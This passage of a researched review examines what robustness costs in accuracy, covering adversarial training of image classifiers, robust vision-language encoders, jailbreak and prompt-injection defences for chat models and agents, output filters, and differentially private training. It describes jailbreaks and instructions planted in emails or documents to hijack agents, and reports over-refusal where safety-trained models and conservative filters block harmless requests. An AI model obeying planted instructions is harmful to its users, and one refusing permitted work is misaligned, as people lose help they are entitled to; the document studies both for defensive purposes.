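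Differences in training data can hide part of the cost too. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR models used extra data, while many of the matched reference models were trained only on the standard training set. Extra data also raises ordinary accuracy, as the unlabelled-image experiments on CIFAR-10 showed.

Bunzel states that the gap is "universally negative", which is true of the averages but not of every model. One robust model is 0.40 points more accurate than its proxy on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ2 limit, and another is 0.39 points more accurate than its exact match on ImageNet. A third is 0.17 points ahead of its proxy. These differences are too small, given how rough the references are, to show that the models lost no accuracy by being robust. Some of the paper's figure captions also conflict with its tables. One caption gives the highest clean accuracy of any robust CIFAR-10 model as 64%,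 but the average in the tables is 87.5%.

### The most robust models

The average robust ImageNet model published in 2019 had a clean accuracy of 62.6%, 25 points below the best ordinary model of that year. By 2024 the average was 77.4% and the difference was under 14 points.

The highest robust accuracy in all four of Bunzel's tests belongs to models that use MeanSparse, a method from Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024). It modifies a finished robust network without retraining it:

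1. Run the training images through the network and record the mean and standard deviation of each channel's values just before each activation function.
2. Choose a threshold, as a multiple of the standard deviation.
3. From then on, replace any value within the threshold of its channel's mean with the mean itself, and leave the others unchanged.

MeanSparse suppresses small variations of a model's features around their mean, which carry little information about what an image shows but which an attacker can exploit. On CIFAR-10, it raised robust accuracy from 73.7% to 75.3%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 93.6%. On ImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 59.6% to 62.1%, with almost no change in clean accuracy.

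The robust accuracy figures may be too high. When a value is inside the threshold, changing it slightly doesn't affect the output, so the attacker's gradient there is zero. Defences that obscure gradients can look stronger than they are. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of k-WTA, an earlier defence that kept only the largest activations and later proved to have this problem. AutoAttack reduces the risk by including one attack that doesn't use gradients, and RobustBench also invites attacks designed for particular defences.

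A model outside Bunzel's set reached 83.9% clean and 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet, about five points higher on clean images and nine points higher under attack than Bunzel's most robust ImageNet model. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. They used a method called AdvXL to train the network, which has a billion parameters, on more than a billion captioned web images.

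No later model in these comparisons beats those figures. Bunzel notes that the newest RobustBench entry dates from 2024. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, November 2026) still used four models from the earlier generation as examples of the state of the art. The best of them had 79.7% clean accuracy and 62.3% robust accuracy on a sample of 1,000 ImageNet images.

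### Mixing a robust and an ordinary classifier

Combining the outputs of two networks can also recover clean accuracy. *MixedNUTS* (2024) adjusts a robust classifier's confidence, then takes a weighted average of its class probabilities and those of an ordinary classifier, without retraining either. The combined prediction is meant to follow the ordinary classifier on most unaltered images and the robust one when an attack has fooled the ordinary one.

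| Test (ℓ∞) | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap to best unprotected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MeanSparse | 93.6% | 75.3% | −5.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | MixedNUTS | 95.2% | 69.7% | −4.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | MeanSparse | 75.1% | 44.8% | −21.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | MixedNUTS | 83.1% | 41.8% | −13.0 |
| ImageNet | MeanSparse | 78.8% | 62.1% | −12.2 |
| ImageNet | MixedNUTS | 81.5% | 58.5% | −9.5 |
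| ImageNet | AdvXL | 83.9% | 71.0% | −7.1 |

Mixing helps most on CIFAR-100, where the MixedNUTS model's clean accuracy is eight points higher than the MeanSparse model's and its robust accuracy is three points lower. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy is less than two points higher and its robust accuracy is more than five points lower. The highest clean accuracies among Bunzel's ℓ∞ models all match those of mixtures, either MixedNUTS or an earlier version that used a third network to set the weights.

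Mixing requires extra computation because every image has to pass through both networks. The robust network is still as inaccurate on ordinary images as it was on its own, but the standard network compensates for this.

### More data and larger networks

The AdvXL experiments show how clean and robust accuracy change with scale. This table reports robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, which is weaker than AutoAttack, so these figures are not comparable with those above.

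| Network | Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (smallest) | ImageNet, 1.3 million | 73.4% | 53.0% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet | 75.0% | 55.0% |
| ViT-H (largest) | ImageNet | 76.7% | 54.8% |
| ViT-H | plus 13 million labelled images | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L | plus 400 million web images | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H | plus 1.3 billion web images | 83.3% | 68.2% |

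Going from ViT-L to ViT-H raised only clean accuracy when the models were trained on ImageNet alone, but raised both clean and robust accuracy with more data. This fits the theory that robust learning needs more examples, though the runs with the largest datasets also trained for longer. In the one comparison that kept the network and training length fixed, replacing ImageNet with the 13-million-image set raised clean accuracy by 0.8 points and robust accuracy by 1.1 points.

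Architecture had a less consistent effect. ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional design, slightly beat a transformer of similar size when both were trained on ImageNet alone. After training with 400 million web images, the transformer was 2.6 points more accurate on ordinary images and 3.7 points more accurate under attack.

These results establish that robust models become more accurate with scale, but not that they lose less accuracy relative to ordinary models, which also improve with scale. The AdvXL comparison doesn't include an ordinary model with the same architecture and training data. AdvXL's 83.9% accuracy is only about one percentage point above what *A Light Recipe* got from ordinary training on ImageNet.

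Training at this scale takes a lot of computation, since a ten-step attack makes each training step require about nine times as much. AdvXL reduces this by using small images and a one-step attack for most of training, then switching briefly to full-size images and a three-step attack. The largest model still took about 15 times as much computation as the previous best model, but without these shortcuts it would have taken more than 300 times as much.

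CIFAR-10 has few real images, so developers generate synthetic ones. Bartoldson and colleagues trained the network behind the CIFAR-10 MeanSparse record on 500 million samples, with about seven synthetic images for every real one. A network trained only on synthetic images still reached 93.3% clean and 71.7% robust accuracy. A network less than a third the size of the previous record holder, trained on more images with the same amount of compute, had robust accuracy about one percentage point higher.

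### A training method from 2026

Most newer methods work with small networks and standard data, where the gains are modest. In *Robust Alignment* (2026), Wang and colleagues turned their finding about images near the decision boundary into a training method called RAAT. It makes two changes to standard adversarial training:

- Images near the decision boundary get weaker alterations than the rest.
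- The developer makes two randomly cropped or otherwise modified copies of each image, alters both adversarially and blends them. An extra loss term then pushes the prediction for the blend towards the same blend of the predictions for the two copies before the attack.

On CIFAR-10, RAAT raised the clean accuracy of ResNet-18, a small network, from 82.9% to 83.7% and its robust accuracy from 46.7% to 47.9%. Bunzel reports 93.0% clean accuracy for an unprotected ResNet-18, so the loss in clean accuracy fell from about 10.1 points to 9.3. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose from 56.6% to 58.5%, but an existing method had already matched that. With a larger network, clean accuracy hardly changed on either dataset.

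Gains of this size are hard to distinguish from differences in how researchers train their baselines. Gonçalves and colleagues also applied standard adversarial training to ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and got 85.0% clean and 44.3% robust accuracy. That clean accuracy is two points above RAAT's baseline and also above RAAT's own result. Their own method, which rescales activations inside the network, raised robust accuracy to 47.3% and lowered clean accuracy to 84.4%. The two methods, both from 2026, therefore reach similar clean and robust accuracy, although RAAT appears to improve clean accuracy over its baseline while the rescaling method appears to reduce it.

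### Predicting the limit of robust accuracy

In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far more computation could take robustness on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and fitted a formula to the resulting test loss:

loss = E(1 + F)^κ + A/N^α + B(1 + F)^λ/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. F measures how much the synthetic images differ from real ones, and is 0 for a perfect match. The other letters are constants estimated from the training runs. The second and third terms shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow. The first term is the loss that remains, and it is smallest when F is 0.

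According to the fitted formula, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate, so a hundred times more computation should go into roughly ten times more parameters and ten times more images. The formula also predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, while the study's best model used a little over 10²¹. Running 10³⁰ operations would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

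That prediction extrapolates the curve about a billionfold beyond the largest run, for one family of networks on one dataset. A better training method or architecture would give a different curve, so 90% is best read as the limit of the 2024 approach. The formula predicts performance under attack, not the clean accuracy gap.

Three members of the research team classified the 2,629 altered test images that had fooled their best model, to see whether people would do better. Their average accuracy across all 10,000 images was 90.5%, assuming they would also have correctly classified the 7,371 that the model got right. The estimate that about a tenth of attacked images no longer fit their labels comes from this result.

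The true share may be lower, because the three people also misclassified more than a tenth of the same images before the attack, so the attack did not cause all of their errors. Under a stricter rule, which also used answers from GPT-4, 727 of the 10,000 images no longer clearly showed their labelled class. In 39% of those, the classifier and most of the three people chose the same wrong class. Leaving out the 727 images raises the classifier's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

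Robust models that share people's mistakes on some images may still see other images differently. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images, each designed to make two of four robust ImageNet classifiers choose different classes, and asked 60 people to choose between the same two classes. Each classifier agreed with people about half the time on the images designed around it. The average had to be 50%, because any answer a person gave matched one of the two classifiers. A more informative test used 17 other robust models that had no part in making the images. They agreed with people 67% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time.

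### Guarantees from random noise

All the robust accuracies so far are upper limits on true robust accuracy. A certified defence provides a proof that no alteration within the radius can change a prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of images that a model classifies correctly with such a proof, so it is a lower limit on robust accuracy. RobustBench mostly tracks defences without proofs.

Randomised smoothing is a certified defence that works with any classifier. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every colour value, classifies many noisy copies of the image, and returns the most common answer. Suppose the top class wins on a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half. An alteration of ℓ2 size r shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. In the worst case, the top class's share falls to

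Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/s)

Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If r is less than s × Φ⁻¹(p), the top class's share of the noisy copies stays above one half, so the answer stays the same. With s = 0.5 and p = 84%, the guaranteed radius is 0.5. With s = 0.25, p must be 98% to guarantee the same radius.

More noise allows a larger radius, but it also hides details that the classifier needs, which lowers accuracy even on images that no one has attacked. Classifying thousands of copies of each image is also slow.

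The guarantee suits ℓ2 limits much better than the ℓ∞ limits used in most of the tests above. An ImageNet image at the usual input size has about 150,000 colour values, so shifting all of them by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 6.1. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all got the same answer, the guaranteed radius at 99.9% confidence would be at most about 3.8 times the noise's standard deviation. A radius of 6.1 would therefore require a standard deviation of 1.6, while colour values only range from 0 to 1. An ℓ2 guarantee of 0.5 covers an ℓ∞ change of only a third of one step on the 0–255 scale.

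### Image encoders in vision-language models

Many models that answer questions about pictures rely on CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and text into comparable lists of numbers. CLIP can classify an image without further training by finding the closest match among phrases such as "a photo of a dog". LLaVA, an open vision-language model, feeds the output of CLIP's image encoder to a language model, so a developer can make LLaVA more robust by replacing only the encoder.

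*Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to train a robust encoder, all of which continue training CLIP on images altered within a radius of 4/255. FARE trains the encoder to give an altered image the same output that the original CLIP gives the unaltered one. The paper's own method, DAFT, also pulls the output towards the image's caption and away from the most similar wrong caption.

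| Measure | Original CLIP | FARE | DAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, 11 datasets, clean | 76.4% | 58.3% | 57.4% |
| Classification, attacked at 2/255 | 0.0% | 37.7% | 38.9% |
| LLaVA question answering, clean | 55.3% | 48.1% | 47.5% |
| LLaVA question answering, attacked at 2/255 | 2.5% | 29.0% | 30.1% |
| LLaVA captions, clean (CIDEr score) | 102.4 | 82.7 | 80.8 |

CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches human-written captions. Accuracy falls by 18 or 19 points on classification and by 7 or 8 on question answering. The classification drop is more than twice the average for robust ImageNet classifiers of the same architecture.

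The averages again combine very different results. With DAFT, accuracy fell by only 4 points on Caltech101, a set of everyday objects, but from 63.1% to 16.3% on satellite images. Among the question-answering tests, accuracy fell most on questions that require reading text in a picture, from 45.3% to 25.2%. On VizWiz, another question-answering set, accuracy rose from 38.8% to 42.4%.

Some of this loss probably comes from doing the extra training on a narrow, fairly small set of captioned photographs. We can't separate that effect from the loss caused by robustness without a version of CLIP that had the same extra training on unaltered images. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) supports this explanation. It uses altered images from the start of CLIP's training on web-scale data, and again when training LLaVA to follow instructions, and reports "little-to-no cost in clean data performance".

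Robust encoders can also do worse on images that differ from the usual benchmarks for natural reasons. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested vision-language models on such images in classification, question answering and segmentation (marking out the objects in a picture). Robust versions of CLIP did worse than the original in most cases.

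## What does robustness cost language models?

Adversarial training usually lowers a chat model's scores on exam-style benchmarks by a few points at most, but it can make the model refuse many more harmless requests. Agents, which are language models that use tools such as email and databases, may also finish fewer of their ordinary tasks.

### How text differs from images

An attacker can shift every colour value in an image slightly without changing what it shows. In text, the smallest possible change adds, removes or replaces a token, and adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Researchers therefore can't assume that the correct answer stays the same for every change below a certain size. They have to specify which changes a model should withstand, such as swapping a word for a synonym or rewording a request without changing its purpose.

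Language models convert each token into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. A developer can adjust those numbers along the gradient, as with colour values in an image, but the resulting embedding usually doesn't match any real token.

An image classifier's answer is right or wrong, but a chat model writes free text and can acceptably refuse a harmful request in many ways, so researchers usually have another language model judge the responses. Instead of clean accuracy, they measure benchmark scores, the share of harmless tasks that the model completes, and how often it refuses harmless requests (over-refusal).

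### Early results on text classifiers

In text classification, altering embeddings during training often raised clean accuracy. *FreeLB* (2019) did this while fine-tuning the language models BERT and RoBERTa. Average scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, rose from 78.3 to 79.4 for BERT-base and from 88.5 to 88.8 for RoBERTa-large.

*SMART* (2019) penalised changes in the output when the embeddings shifted slightly, much like the second term of TRADES. It raised BERT's accuracy from 84.5% to 85.6% on a task with about 393,000 training examples, and from 63.5% to 71.2% on one with about 2,500. The larger gain on the smaller dataset fits Tsipras and colleagues' finding that adversarial training helps most when data are scarce. But SMART also limits how far each update can move the model, which may explain part of the gain.

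In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) aimed to prove that no combination of allowed word swaps could change a prediction. Their method calculates, layer by layer, a range that contains every value the network could produce under those swaps, then trains the network to favour the correct class across that range. On film reviews, a convolutional network's clean accuracy fell from 89% to 81%, while its accuracy under an attack that searched for damaging swaps rose from about 8% to 75%.

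FreeLB and SMART train a model to be stable only under small changes to its embeddings, which mainly discourages overfitting. A proof of robustness to word swaps has to account for larger changes, because one swap can move an embedding much further and an attacker can swap many words at once. A review with 100 replaceable words and eight alternatives for each has about 10⁹⁵ versions, and the proof must cover all of them. The calculated ranges are also wider than what the network can really produce, so the model loses some accuracy by training against cases that can't occur.

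### Training chat models to refuse altered requests

A jailbreak is an altered harmful request that gets a chat model to give help it would normally refuse. Adversarial training against jailbreaks typically combines two losses. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, build on an objective of this form:

min over θ of E[ log p(h | x + v) − log p(s | x + v) ] − E[ log p(a | u) ]

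Here x is a harmful request, h is a harmful answer, and s is a safe answer, usually a refusal. The alteration v changes the embeddings of x to make h more likely. The first average makes the model favour s over h despite the alteration. The second average preserves the model's ordinary behaviour, using an ordinary request u and a good answer a.

Without a training term that preserves ordinary behaviour, a model can do well by refusing everything. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, tested this on Llama-3-8B with XSTest, which includes 250 harmless prompts that sound risky, such as "How do I kill a Python process?" After one round of training, the model answered 75.6% of them with this term and none without it. With a simpler training method, the figures were 40.4% and 1.2%.

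Altering embeddings takes only a few gradient steps per example, while altering the text itself requires trying many candidates. Akhondzadeh and colleagues evaluated about 228,000 attempts per round for Llama-3-8B. But real attackers can only send text, and a reworded request may be far from any altered embedding. The MixAT method therefore alters both. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, MixAT stopped more attacks than the embedding-only method CAT on one model and fewer on another, with similar effects on benchmark scores. This doesn't suggest that either kind of alteration consistently lowers benchmark scores more.

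Their own addition, WARDEN, changes how training averages the loss. It weights each altered request in proportion to e^(loss/τ), so requests with higher loss count for more. A request with a loss of 3 gets about 7.4 times the weight of one with a loss of 1 when τ = 1, but only about 1.2 times the weight when τ = 10. Training either learns τ gradually or recalculates it at every step.

The table shows selected results. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and CAPO is an embedding method that uses no ordinary examples.

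| Model | Training | Attacks that succeed | MMLU | Harmless queries completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 85.6% | 59.1% | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B | CAT + WARDEN, learned τ | 3.9% | 56.7% | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B | CAPO + WARDEN, recalculated τ | 12.1% | 56.5% | 47.5% |
| Mistral-7B | Original | 85.0% | 54.4% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | CAT + WARDEN, learned τ | 5.6% | 53.7% | 95% |
| Llama-2-7B | Original | 11.3% | 45.7% | 100% |
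| Llama-2-7B | CAT + WARDEN, learned τ | 7.8% | 46.1% | 97.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 5.0% | 64.9% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | CAT + WARDEN, learned τ | 0.0% | 63.6% | 65% |
| Llama-3-8B | CAT + WARDEN, recalculated τ | 4.5% | 64.0% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | MixAT + WARDEN, learned τ | 1.3% | 63.5% | 100% |

MMLU scores fell by about three points at most, but the number of harmless queries completed fell as low as 19 out of 40. With so few queries, a difference of one or two means little, but a drop of 14 or 21 is clearly real. The extra refusals didn't always improve protection. The CAPO version of Zephyr completed fewer than half as many harmless queries as the CAT version and also let through more attacks.

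### Over-refusal that exam scores miss

The harmless queries in the WARDEN tests are simple. XSTest is harder because its prompts resemble harmful requests, and the losses on it are much larger.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues compare several defences with their own, ASD. In ASD, the model writes a response to an altered harmful request while a frozen copy of the model sees the original request. At each token, training moves the model's probabilities towards those of the copy, which will usually refuse. This teaches the model to return to a refusal even after it has begun to comply. In the table, "any attack succeeds" is the share of 100 harmful requests for which at least one of five kinds of attack worked.

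| Model | Defence | Any attack succeeds | MMLU | Harmless XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 100% | 78.9% | 84.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DAT | 44% | 77.3% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ASD | 14% | 78.2% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DAT, then ASD | 1% | 75.5% | 35.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 100% | 63.8% | 80.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | Circuit breakers | 98% | 63.6% | 79.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | LAT | 96% | 61.9% | 52.8% |
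| Llama-3-8B | DAT | 47% | 63.1% | 42.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | ASD | 8% | 63.3% | 44.0% |

ASD lowered Qwen's score by less than a point on MMLU and by 53 points on XSTest. The model's refusal rate rose from 8% to 68% on prompts with a harmless double meaning, and from 4% to 64% on figurative language, which suggests that it reacts to alarming words.

Some of these refusals are less damaging than others. After DAT, Qwen replied "Sorry, I can't do that." to 112 of the 250 harmless prompts. The ASD model gave only one flat refusal, and some of its 169 indirect ones contained useful information. In one case, it called stopping a Python process inappropriate but then gave the commands to do it.

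### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *AdvChain*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned such models on 1,000 examples with deliberate mistakes in the reasoning. The reasoning starts to go along with a harmful request in 800 of them and starts to refuse a harmless request in the other 200, then corrects itself in both cases. This is adversarial training only in a loose sense, because a separate model writes the mistakes in advance and no attacker searches for the worst alteration during training.

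| Test | DeepSeek-R1-7B before | After | Qwen3-4B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 92.8% | 93.4% | 97.0% | 96.2% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 51.3% | 49.3% | 71.4% | 69.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 37.6% | 36.5% | 53.0% | 52.4% |
| Over-refusal on XSTest | 16.8% | 18.0% | 10.8% | 12.5% |

Five of the six benchmark scores fell, by two points at most. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so two points on that test is less than one problem. These differences are too small to establish a loss on any one test, but since most scores fell, there may be a slight loss overall.

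Two other safety training methods increased over-refusal much more than AdvChain did. Starting from the same DeepSeek model, STAR-1 raised it to 42.0% and RealSafe-R1 to 66.4%. On one benchmark of direct harmful requests, RealSafe-R1 gave unsafe answers to 2.0% of requests, compared with 4.5% for AdvChain and 8.0% for STAR-1.

### Agents that ignore planted instructions

An attacker can plant instructions in an email, web page or document that an agent will read. The user's request is still harmless, and the agent may need the rest of the text to carry it out. An agent that stops whenever it sees something suspicious is safe, but it leaves these requests unfinished.

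*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this cost on 97 harmless tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that covers office work, messaging, travel and banking. The researchers used automated attackers to collect planted instructions that worked, then trained agents against them in two ways. Fine-tuning teaches the agent to copy the actions it took when the document had no planted instruction. Reinforcement learning lets the agent try the user's task and gives a reward of 1 if it finishes the task without obeying the planted instruction, and 0 otherwise.

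Before this training, Qwen3-4B completed 61.9% of the harmless tasks and Llama-8B completed 40.2%. The table shows their completion rates after training, along with the success rate of the strongest of three new attacks on 40 test cases.

| Model | Source of training attacks | Tasks completed, reinforcement learning | Attack success | Tasks completed, fine-tuning | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
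| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 54.6% | 27.5% | 49.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | PISmith | 60.8% | 47.5% | 53.6% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | PIPETTE | 59.8% | 20.0% | 58.8% | 2.5% |
| Llama-8B | RL-Hammer | 29.9% | 25.0% | 15.5% | 15.0% |
| Llama-8B | PISmith | 25.8% | 27.5% | 16.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama-8B | PIPETTE | 35.1% | 10.0% | 29.9% | 5.0% |

With the two older attack collections, Qwen lost between 1 and 12 points and Llama between 10 and 25. Fine-tuning stopped more attacks than reinforcement learning in every row, but the agent also completed fewer tasks. Better attack data reduced this trade-off. PISmith found more working attacks than RL-Hammer but tended to repeat a few strategies in different words. PIPETTE rewards its attacker for finding new strategies, and fine-tuning on its collection led to the fewest successful attacks and the smallest loss of completed tasks.

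He and colleagues suggest why the usual methods are costly. Fine-tuning gives no guidance once the agent departs from the recorded actions. Reinforcement learning gives the same zero to an agent that obeys the attacker and to one that ignores the attacker but quits early. Their own method also scores each token y:

score(y) = log [ p(y | told to ignore the planted text) / p(y | told to obey it) ]

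A positive score means the token is more likely when the agent ignores the planted instruction, so training can discourage the agent from following that instruction without discouraging it from doing the rest of the task. Trained with this method on their own attack data, Qwen completed 65.0% of harmless tasks and Llama completed 41.2%. Those are gains of only three tasks and one task, respectively, so it is safe to conclude that the loss disappeared but not that the agents improved.

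Larger models also kept nearly all of their ability. Qwen3.6-27B fell from 93.8% to 92.8% and GPT-OSS-20B from 50.5% to 49.5%, a drop of one task each. The strongest attack's success rate against Qwen3.6-27B fell from 70% to 5%. When documents contained instructions planted by that attack, the model finished 90.0% of user tasks, down from 97.5%.

### Does over-refusal buy robustness?

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) compared the over-refusal rates of 21 open models with how often they gave harmful answers to toxic prompts. The correlation was −0.03, effectively zero. Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of harmless prompts and gave harmful answers to 0.2% of toxic ones, while Airavata-7B did worse on both measures, at 40.7% and 11.7%.

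That zero correlation depends heavily on one model, Airavata. Without it, the correlation in the published rates is about −0.4, so models that refused more harmless prompts tended to give fewer harmful answers. With so few models, this could be chance, but the audit is only weak evidence that the two rates are unrelated.

A correlation across models also can't show what happens when a developer makes one model more cautious. The 21 models differ in size, training data and general competence, and a weak model may misjudge harmless and harmful prompts alike. That would hide a trade-off within each model.

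The measure of harm also has problems. The toxic prompts were fixed rather than adapted to the model by an attacker. Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to only 0.3% of them, but Akhondzadeh and colleagues found a successful attack on it for each of their 100 harmful requests. The audit's two judges also agreed closely on over-refusal (a correlation of 0.99) but poorly on harmful answers (0.36), and noise in a measure tends to push its correlation with other measures towards zero.

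Experiments that start from the same model are more informative. Zhu and colleagues kept their training set at 1,000 examples and varied the mix. More examples of resisting harmful requests lowered attack success, while more examples of overcoming needless caution lowered over-refusal. This is a trade-off within one method, but the choice of method also matters. On Llama-3-8B, LAT lost 27 points on XSTest and at least one attack still succeeded on 96% of requests, while ASD lost 36 points and reduced that figure to 8%. A model can therefore over-refuse without being robust, although every defence in that comparison that stopped most attacks also caused over-refusal.

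### Filters outside the model

A developer can instead leave the model unchanged and add a filter that blocks dangerous exchanges. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one such system, aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic used its chat model, Claude, to generate example conversations from written rules about what is allowed, then trained one classifier on these to check requests and another to check responses.

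The filters cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, but the increase wasn't statistically significant. An earlier prototype had refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The filters also increased computation by 23.7%.

The successor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), uses far less compute. It starts with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the numbers the chat model already computes while writing its response. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier that reads both sides of the conversation, and the system then uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to block.

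| System | Computation (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attack attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both sides | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system needs about 1% extra computation and cuts refusals by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the 0.38% is an increase measured in a small sample of earlier traffic. The drop is about a third when the final system is compared with the older design as Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it. The final system refuses slightly more often than the two intermediate ones. It has the lowest rate of serious weaknesses, but that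 rate is based on one discovery in 198,000 attempts, compared with two in 226,000 for the single classifier.

Even so, one refusal in 2,000 requests is a tiny loss compared with the effect of adversarial training on XSTest scores. The two figures measure different things, because XSTest consists almost entirely of prompts that sound dangerous, which are rare in ordinary traffic.

Filters for agents can reduce task completion in ways that tests on harmless tasks don't show. In tests by He and colleagues, a filter called PromptGuard didn't reduce Qwen3-4B's completion of harmless tasks. But when documents contained planted instructions, completion of the user's tasks fell from 44.5% without the filter to 25.5% with it, because the filter discards the whole document, including the information the agent needs.

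Models also lose more accuracy when a filter covers broader subjects. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has filters for cybersecurity and for biology in general, and most blocked requests go to a weaker model. Anthropic describes these safeguards as "deliberately conservative" and accepts that harmless technical work sometimes triggers them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests of the model, reports that its score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.2% to 55.6%. On a benchmark of agent tasks, the model passed 22.8% of those it handled itself, and the weaker model passed 17.6% of the rest. The overall rate of 22.0% implies that the filters diverted about 15% of the tasks. The diverted tasks may also have been harder, so the filters may not account for the whole difference.

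Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms. The next version allows a cleaner measurement because Anthropic offers it under two names with different safeguards. Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, reports that on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, the model scored 55.8% as Fable 5.1 with the standard safeguards and 60.9% as Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards for trusted users.

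## Why does differentially private training lower accuracy?

DP-SGD lowers accuracy in two ways. Clipping biases the average gradient, which can steer training towards the wrong parameters. The added noise makes each update less precise, though it doesn't bias the average. Larger batches reduce the noise but don't remove the bias from clipping.

### Clipping

Clipping reduces the influence of examples with large gradients. *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD* (Chen, Wu and Hong, 2020) illustrates this with one parameter, x, and three training examples whose targets are −3, −3 and 9. Each example's loss is half the squared distance from x to its target, so its gradient is x minus the target. The average loss is lowest at the mean of the targets, x = 1.

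At x = 0, a clipping norm of C = 1 reverses the update:

| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Average | Effect on x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 3 | −9 | −1 | Rises towards 1 |
| Clipped gradient | 1 | 1 | −1 | ⅓ | Falls away from 1 |

Training with clipped gradients settles at x = −2.5, where the average loss is 22.1 instead of 16. After clipping, the third example's gradient is no larger than either of the others, so the result moves from the mean towards the median.

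Clipping can also stall training. With two examples, at −3 and 3, the clipped gradients cancel whenever the parameter x is between −2 and 2, so x can stop anywhere in that range.

These examples are deliberately lopsided or extreme. Chen and colleagues prove that if per-example gradients are distributed symmetrically around their true average, clipping keeps the expected update aligned with that average, even if it shortens almost every gradient. In private training on two real datasets, the gradients started out asymmetric but soon became roughly symmetric.

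*DP-SGD with weight clipping* (2023) reports that, on two tabular datasets, the average clipped gradient shrank during training but moved further from the true average gradient. The model therefore converged to a point other than the optimum.

Some of the difference between the two averages may be harmless. *Bias-Aware Minimisation* (2023) splits the private gradient into a multiple of the ordinary batch gradient and an error perpendicular to it. If the multiple is positive but too small, a developer can compensate by raising the learning rate, but no learning rate can correct the perpendicular error, because it changes the gradient's direction.

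Raising the clipping threshold C reduces the bias from clipping but adds noise, because the noise has a standard deviation of σC. Lowering C stops helping once C is smaller than nearly all the gradient norms, because lowering it further shrinks the clipped gradients and the noise by the same factor, which has the same effect as lowering the learning rate.

### Noise

For a model with d parameters, the noise that DP-SGD adds to the summed gradient has a total length of about σC√d. Dividing by the batch size B gives the noise in the averaged gradient:

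length of noise ≈ σC√d/B

The average clipped gradient is at most C long, and it only reaches that length if every example's gradient points the same way. Suppose a model has a billion parameters and σ = 0.614, roughly the settings of VaultGemma, a language model that Google trained with DP. The square root of a billion is about 31,600, so the noise has these lengths:

- about 19C with a batch of 1,024
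- about 0.04C with a batch of 518,000

The noise vector is at least 19 times as long as the average gradient with the smaller batch, but can be a small fraction of the gradient's length with the larger batch.

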